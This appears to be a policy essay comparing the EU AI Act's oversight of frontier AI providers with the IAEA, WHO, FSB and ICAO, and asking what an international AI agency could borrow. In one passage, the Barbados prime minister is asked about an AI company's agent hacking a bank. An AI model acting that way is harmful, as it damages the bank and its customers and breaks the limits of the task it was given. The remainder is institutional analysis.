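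That is a good argument against letting courts choose the Office's cases, but it assumes that the political bodies know which cases the Office has decided not to pursue. Two members of Parliament could join the open letter about OpenAI and Anthropic because the incidents were public, but they could not have protested about an alert that the Office had closed without telling anyone outside the Commission and the panel. Members may also disagree about tougher enforcement, particularly when it could lead to American tariffs.

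Parliament has already dealt with a similar problem in banking. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and much of what it knows would be dangerous to publish. EU law therefore lets the chair and vice-chairs of the responsible parliamentary committee question the head of the bank's supervisory board in private. A similar rule for the AI Office would let a few members of Parliament hear which alerts the Office had closed and why. They could use that information to decide when to ask for an investigation, though they still could not order one.

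## What could an international AI agency borrow from this arrangement, and what could it not?

An international agency could copy most of the rules on the scientific panel, since they require little more than a group of experts and a secretariat that responds to them. It could not copy the Commission's power to demand documents from companies or fine them, because that power depends on EU law, EU courts and access to the EU market. An agency created by treaty would deal mainly with governments, and the home governments of the leading AI developers would probably want a vote on its decisions.

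### Who is proposing an international body?

Canada wants a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September 2026 and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, wants it to resemble the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

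The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU. It decides by consensus, its charter creates no legal obligations, and it does not inspect banks. But each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. A technology board could similarly list the riskiest AI models and leave national regulators to impose duties.

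Testing models before release would go well beyond what the FSB does. Someone would have to decide whether a model had passed, and Carney and Solomon do not appear to say who. If the board decided by consensus, as the FSB does, the United States could block an unfavourable verdict on an American model.

*AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called on 3 December for something to be set up very quickly. But when reporters asked him in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to Canadian legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

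UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. It would include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), but he has left open who would do the overseeing. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold them to that deadline.

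The UN already has two bodies for AI. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as giving every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as giving them all the same evidence. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise existing research, but they cannot demand documents from a company or issue a warning that requires an answer. In their preliminary report, they warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

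Older proposals are more specific about an agency's powers. In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their use.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on civil aviation. It would certify countries rather than inspect companies. Countries would qualify if their own regulators met international standards, and members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries. Co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

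The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, went furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance.

The United States is the main obstacle to all of these. In September, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that 20 countries at the UN had called for stronger oversight of AI, while the US rejected any push to regulate it. The same month, President Trump and some technology executives agreed on an approach based mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

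Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will help. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so a narrow majority would not be enough. That makes an informal body like the FSB more likely in the near term than an agency with inspectors.

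### In the IAEA, states take the final decision

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency because it inspects a dangerous technology in countries that distrust each other. Its inspectors check that governments have not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The 35-state Board then decides whether the country has broken its obligations.

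| | EU AI Act | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | The AI Office | Inspectors employed by the agency |
| Who decides whether there is a breach? | The European Commission | The Board of Governors |
| What do states do? | Advise through the AI Board | Vote on the Board of Governors |
| What can follow? | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of a model | Loss of assistance or membership rights, and a report to the UN Security Council |
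| Who can challenge the finding? | The company, in the EU courts | Nobody, under the standard inspection agreement |

The EU gives the final decision to its executive, while the IAEA gives it to states. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a country take most disputes to arbitration, but not the Board of Governors' findings on diversion of nuclear material.

The difference can delay a finding by years. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations over a long period. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran, and the Board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. In 2004 the IAEA also learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but never found South Korea non-compliant. South Korea had cooperated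 and the quantities were tiny, but it also had more allies on the Board than Iran did.

States have a fair reason for keeping this decision, because a finding can lead to sanctions or even war, and the inspectors don't have to answer for either. It also helps that the staff's report exists before the vote. Governments can decline to act on it, but they can't easily suppress it. The EU's panel has less protection, since the AI Office can close an alert without telling governments.

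The developers' home states would almost certainly have seats on an AI agency's board. The IAEA's Statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the United States and China would expect the same for AI. Each would then vote on its own companies. A treaty could limit their influence by letting staff findings stand unless a large majority of states overturned them, but both governments would first have to agree to that rule.

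### What would a treaty body lack?

The European arrangement depends on five things the EU had before the AI Act. The table shows what each one lets the Commission do, and what an agency without it would have to do instead.

| What the EU has | What the Commission can do with it | What a treaty body would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Law that binds companies directly | Demand documents from a provider, order changes and impose fines | Ask the company's government to do so |
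| A court whose jurisdiction nobody can refuse | Settle disputes over its powers and defend its fines | Negotiate, or go to arbitration if the treaty provides for it |
| A large market | Make foreign companies answer, and withdraw their models | Persuade its members to close their markets together |
| A budget that states are legally obliged to fund | Keep testers and computers during a long dispute | Rely on contributions that a large member can withhold |
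| Officials whom governments already accept | Choose who examines a model | Get a government's consent to the people it sends |

At the November summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, and she said it should. If the bank were in Ireland, the Commission could write to the American developer, demand its records and threaten a fine. An agency created by treaty would normally have to write to Washington instead. The US government could demand the records and pass them on, but if it replied that they concerned national security, the agency would know only what the bank could tell it.

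Even a government that wanted to help might need a new law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts directly, although the United States had promised by treaty to comply with it. A demand from an AI agency would probably not be binding in American law either, unless Congress made it so. The EU could solve this problem for its own territory by requiring companies to answer the agency, as it already requires them to answer the Commission, but this would not help with a developer that stays out of the European market.

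The lack of a court would hurt companies as well as the agency. OpenAI can ask EU judges whether the Commission may examine a model that is still in testing. International organisations normally have immunity in national courts, so a company whose weights leaked from an AI agency might have nobody to sue. Governments would have good reason to refuse the agency access to weights until the treaty gave companies a remedy. The treaty could create a tribunal, but the International Court of Justice could not hear disputes without the consent of the states involved. The United States ended its general acceptance of that court's jurisdiction in 1986, and China does not generally accept its jurisdiction either.

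Market access is the easiest of the five to replace. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wants to require companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market, allAfrica reports. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes safe AI as a "common responsibility". Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November. If those countries closed their markets to companies that refused, they would have something like the Commission's power to withdraw a model, without an agency. But they would have to act together, because a company can give up a small market like Barbados more easily than a large one like France.

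Mottley suggested a simpler version for small states. Her government would buy a model only if it could cut off access to the model in an emergency. This needs only a contract, although a small buyer may not get such a clause.

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an international AI agency that criticised American companies could lose a similar share of its funding. One way to reduce this risk is to charge fees. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets nearly all its income from companies and inventors who use its patent and trademark services. An AI agency could likewise charge developers for evaluations, provided that they needed its certificate to sell their models. Otherwise they could stop paying.

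Governments' consent to the agency's staff may be the hardest part of the EU arrangement to replace. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, as its agreement with the agency allowed. A government worried about its leading company's secrets would want the same right to bar inspectors, while the AI Act only gives providers a chance to object.

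An agency that lacked all five could still study public evidence, test models that companies offered voluntarily and publish its findings. States might give it more powers later. They could use the EU's *Meroni* test as a drafting guide and delegate only tasks that the treaty defines precisely.

### Which parts could it copy?

Six features of the European arrangement need none of the five preconditions. The UN panel already has two of these features in a different form. The General Assembly could add some of the others without a treaty, because it created the panel by resolution and can amend that resolution.

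The most valuable feature to borrow is the experts' right to start work on their own initiative. Members of an international panel could examine published test results or reports from victims without asking any government. The danger is that experts from rival countries would use the right against each other's companies, or that governments would accuse them of doing so. The panel could reduce this danger by relying only on public evidence until a majority had voted to continue. The EU doesn't pay members for this work, but an international panel should, because otherwise experts with wealthy employers would write most of the warnings.

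The voting thresholds would transfer easily. A panel of 40 would need 21 votes for an alert and 14 for a request for documents. The UN panel may have no more than two members of the same nationality, so experts from at least 11 countries would have to support an alert, and from at least seven to support a request. No single government could pass or block either by controlling its own nationals. A large alliance could, and members who feared trouble at home could help it block an alert by abstaining, since abstentions count against an alert.

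An international agency would need two deadlines, one for the agency to answer its experts and one for governments to answer the agency. For the first, states could copy the EU's two weeks and add a duty to give reasons, which the EU left out. The second has a precedent in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must respond within 24 hours when the World Health Organization (WHO) asks it to verify a report of a possible international emergency. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

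That deadline has not always worked. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and it received information on 3 January. A government can also answer on time and reveal nothing. The agency would need a rule requiring it to tell all members when an answer is late or empty, which is about the strongest sanction it could apply on its own.

Informing states before acting is the part of the arrangement most likely to go wrong. The AI Office can safely tell the AI Board about an alert because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are not on the board. Both would be on an international board, and an American representative could learn that the agency was about to question an American company and warn it the same day. To prevent this, the agency could tell all states that it was acting on an alert but withhold the company's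 name until its request had gone out. The IAEA gives some idea of what governments will tolerate. Under its Additional Protocol, an optional agreement for wider inspections, it normally gives 24 hours' notice before visiting a site, and sometimes only two.

Public declarations of interest would have to cover ties to governments as well as companies. The UN panel's members must disclose conflicts of interest, but a researcher at a state university in China or a national laboratory in the United States may depend far more on a government than on any company. Declarations should therefore include state funding, security clearances and military research. Even complete declarations would not reveal pressure applied after the appointment.

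Governments can obstruct their own citizens' work for international bodies. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked one of its members, the Romanian Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report, and Romania then prevented him from travelling to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that UN rules protected him even in his own country, but the opinion could not force Romania to let him leave. An AI panel could let members vote remotely and keep individual votes secret, but these measures would do little to protect a member whose government already knew their views.

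The EU had room on its scientific panel for an expert from every member state, but the UN has 193 members, so an international agency would need regional quotas, combined with a cap such as the UN panel's limit of two per country. This cap would exclude more expertise than the EU's, because much of the world's experience with the most advanced models is in the United States, China and Britain, which would have only six seats between them. The agency could appoint further specialists from those countries as non-voting advisers.

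States could still capture the appointments. In the EU, the Commission avoids this by choosing the scientific panel's members itself. For the UN panel, the Secretary-General proposed a list after an open call, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. This procedure is worth copying because it kept any single government from choosing or blocking the members. If each government nominated its own expert, many would send officials. But an open procedure cannot make a government take the panel's work seriously, and a government that voted against the panel can easily use that vote as an excuse to ignore it.

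### Is the EU the nearest working precedent?

The EU is arguably the nearest precedent for an international agency because no other body both supervises the most advanced models on behalf of many countries and divides the work between officials, independent experts and states. OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered the Commission's questions. An international agency would face many of the same practical problems, including how to choose experts who have worked with the developers.

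In four months of enforcement, the Commission has announced no evaluation or fine. An international agency could use the arrangement as a precedent for how to write its rules, but there is so far only weak evidence that those rules work well.

Other organisations are closer models on particular points. The IAEA has inspected sites in unfriendly countries for decades. Civil aviation shows how a treaty body with no market of its own can rely on a country's market to enforce its standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits countries, but it cannot ground an airline. The US aviation regulator uses ICAO's standards to rate other countries, and airlines from a country that fails may not add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and took more than two years to regain its rating. Trager and colleagues want a similar effect for AI.

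The WHO may be the most instructive comparison, because it doesn't fit the contrast between the EU and the IAEA. When a disease spreads across borders, the Director-General hears a committee of experts and then decides whether to declare an international emergency, without a vote by states. In July 2022 most members of the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, and the Director-General declared one anyway. So governments will sometimes let an international official make the final decision, probably in this case because the declaration does not oblige them to do anything. An AI agency could hold a similar power to declare a model dangerous, as long as each government remained free to decide how to respond.

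The most serious objection to using the EU as a model is that the leading developers' home states are outside it. The Commission has never had to supervise a frontier company whose own government sat on the AI Board and could outvote the company's critics. Its leverage over American companies comes from their wish to sell in the EU market, so its experience offers little guidance on how to persuade the United States to accept inspectors.

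A developer's home state also has powers that the Commission lacks. In 2026 an American export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney saw this as proof of the danger of depending on a few powerful models. The shutdown also shows that the US government can make a developer shut a model down, while the Commission can at most keep the model out of Europe. The Commission may have no authority at all over a model that a company develops in California and never releases.

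The EU's own advisers seem to recognise this weakness. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, calls for more capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and "non-European actors" that develop it.

The objection is a weaker reason to prefer the IAEA than it looks. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. The IAEA's full inspections are for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Like every other body, the IAEA therefore has no experience of supervising the leading powers' most dangerous technology against their wishes.

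Whether the EU or the IAEA is the more useful precedent will depend on who joins. If Canada, the EU and other buyers of AI set up an agency without the United States and China, the EU would be the better guide, and members could use access to their markets to make companies answer to the agency. If the United States and China do join, they are unlikely to let an executive like the Commission make decisions about their companies. The agency would then look more like the IAEA, and the most useful thing it could borrow from the EU would be a panel that can warn every member without first asking the country where the model was built.
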